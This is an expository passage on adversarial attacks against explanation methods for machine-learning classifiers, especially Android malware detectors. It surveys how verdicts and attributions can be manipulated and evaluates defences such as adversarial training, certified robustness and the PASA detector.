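An attacker who can change an input or a model may target the explanation as well as the verdict. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, distinguish three combinations of these targets. The last column of the table applies them to a malware detector.

| Verdict | Explanation | Possible effect on an analyst |
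|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The malware passes as benign, and the explanation shows nothing unusual |
| Stays the same | Changes | The alarm is correct, but it seems to rest on harmless features, so the analyst dismisses it |
| Changes | Changes | The explanation supports the wrong verdict or looks like a technical fault |

Misleading attributions can come from changes to the input, the model or the surrounding system. A dishonest system could, for instance, compute its explanations on a different model from the one that gives the verdicts. Black and colleagues proved that two classifiers can agree on every input and still have very different gradients, so a model can be altered to change its attributions without changing its verdicts. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey this research across machine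 learning and call for tests of explanation methods that account for such manipulation.

Most of the experiments use images, where a tiny change to each pixel can be invisible to people. Warnecke and colleagues point out that such small changes do not carry over directly to malware detectors. A 0-or-1 feature can only change by a whole unit, and careless changes to an app's code are likely to break it. There is also no general way to turn a desired feature vector back into a working app, since one feature may require or rule out another. Warnecke and colleagues nevertheless gave all six methods they compared the lowest rating for robustness. They based the rating on published attacks, not on tests with Android apps, so it reflects a lack of guarantees more than demonstrated failures.

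Malware authors can make more obvious changes than people who alter pictures. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that nobody looks at the bytes of an executable file, so a large change can be as useful as a small one if the program still works. The relevant limit is what an attacker can change in practice, so a guarantee that covers only tiny changes would miss most of what an attacker can do. That limit depends partly on access to the source code.

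The clearest result for Android involves altering the model, not the app. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) reports that someone who controls a neural network that uses Drebin's features and resembles Drebin+ can make its explanations of certain malware point to harmless features, even while the network misses that malware. This threat matters to anyone who uses a detector that others trained, but it is less informative about malware authors, who normally control only their apps.

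### Should similar apps have similar explanations?

Many proposed defences require that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the explanation. A common version limits the distance between two explanations to K times the distance between their inputs, for some fixed K. This requirement enforces stability, which a faithful explanation sometimes lacks.

In the example detector, an app with SEND_SMS and LAUNCHER scores 0.7, and integrated gradients from the empty vector attributes 1 to SEND_SMS, 0 to READ_PHONE_STATE and -0.3 to LAUNCHER. If the app also requests READ_PHONE_STATE, the score stays at 0.7 but the attributions become 0.5, 0.5 and -0.3. They change because READ_PHONE_STATE can now replace SEND_SMS, not because anyone has manipulated anything. A rule that treats every change in attributions at an unchanged score as an attack would reject this reasonable explanation.

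Noppel and Wressnegger observe that a defender who keeps explanations stable helps an attacker who wants to change the verdict without changing the explanation. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the verdict does would instead help an attacker who wants to change both. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of manipulation matters most before choosing a defence.

### Defences and guarantees

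Some defences make the model's score vary more smoothly, by replacing ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, with a rounded version or by penalising sharp bends during training. Others leave the model unchanged and average the explanation over several noisy copies of the input or over several attribution methods. These measures suit pixels better than permissions, because changing a permission from 0 to 1 can cross a smooth bend as easily as a sharp one.

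Adversarial training, a more general defence, adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Noppel used image classifiers and Grad-CAM to compare ordinary adversarial training with versions designed to protect explanations. Attackers who tried to impose a chosen heatmap without changing the classification never succeeded against the three ordinary versions, but often did against several of the specialised ones. The specialised versions that extend ordinary adversarial training also took up to six times as long. Their main advantage was higher accuracy on unaltered images.

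This result is surprising and useful, since developers may already use adversarial training to protect verdicts. However, the training protected the verdicts much less well. When attackers targeted only the classification, accuracy on the altered images rose from 0% to somewhat above 40%. A stable heatmap is of little use if the classification it explains is wrong. Adversarial training for Android detectors would also need altered examples that correspond to working apps.

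Formal guarantees exist for a few cases. For a ReLU network, researchers can compute how far an input may move before any neuron switches on or off. An attacker who stays within this distance cannot change the plain gradient. When features can only be 0 or 1, however, there may be no other real app within this distance. In the example detector, the neuron receives -1 for the app (1,1,1), so the two permissions would have to fall by a total of 1 before it could switch on. The guarantee covers all smaller changes, but no other real app is that close. Within that range the explanation stays at (0, 0, -0.3), which omits both permissions responsible for the alarm.

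Adding random noise to the input many times and combining the results can give another kind of guarantee. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a version that guarantees, with a stated probability, a minimum overlap between the most important features before and after any change up to a certain size. The noisy copies are unlike the data seen in training by a detector trained on zeros and ones. Noppel and Wressnegger also warn that some of their results on how different guarantees relate assume continuous features and may not hold for discrete ones.

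With 0-or-1 features, a developer can instead check every combination of changes up to a certain size, but only if that size is very small. At 0.008 seconds per plain gradient, as on Drebin+, adding each of Drebin's 545,000 features to one app in turn and checking the result would take a little over an hour. Checking every pair would take nearly 38 years. Limiting the check to features that attackers can realistically change would make it more practical. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* offers a starting point with a set of features chosen by hand because they are hard to change without the source code.

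### Using attributions to spot altered inputs

A faithful attribution can help expose an alteration. If an attacker adds harmless features to lower an app's score, those features should appear with large negative values. An analyst might then notice a strange combination, such as strong evidence of text-messaging fraud offset by a few features that serve no purpose in the app.

Researchers have automated related ideas, mainly for images. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) uses SHAP to measure how much each neuron in a network's second-to-last layer contributes to each class. An altered picture of a car may look unchanged to a person but produce a different pattern of contributions. A second classifier learns to use these patterns to distinguish normal inputs from altered ones.

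Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) present PASA, a method that detects altered inputs without needing examples of them, in *Poster: Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*. PASA adds noise to an input and measures how much the prediction and the integrated gradients change. It rejects the input if these changes fall outside the range set by normal inputs. Against alterations that are small in every pixel, it outperformed earlier detectors of its kind by an average of 14% on one image dataset and 35% on another.

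PASA performed worse when attackers kept the total change small instead of limiting the change in each pixel. Bhusal and colleagues explain that such changes barely affect integrated gradients. PASA may have the same weakness on Android, where attackers typically add only a few features to an app. When the attacker also tried to keep the attributions normal, PASA's detection score fell by 25% to 30%, though it still outperformed the alternatives.

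Some defences that rely on explanations fail when an attacker also manipulates the explanations. Noppel tested two that use Grad-CAM to find the suspicious part of an image. The first separated normal from manipulated images almost perfectly with an ordinary manipulated model, but its accuracy was at most 65% when the model had also been altered to keep its explanations unchanged, where guessing gives 50%. The second removes the area Grad-CAM highlights before classifying the image. This reduced the success rate of the ordinary manipulation from 100% to 6%, but the rate stayed at 99% or more when the explanations concealed the manipulation.

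A deletion test gives a malware analyst some protection against a misleading explanation. If an explanation attributes an alarm to harmless features but removing them does not lower the score, something is wrong. However, Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack on LIME and SHAP in which the system recognises the unusual inputs these methods create and treats them differently from real data. A manipulated detector could do the same with an analyst's test inputs, so working apps with the features removed make a safer test than edited feature vectors.
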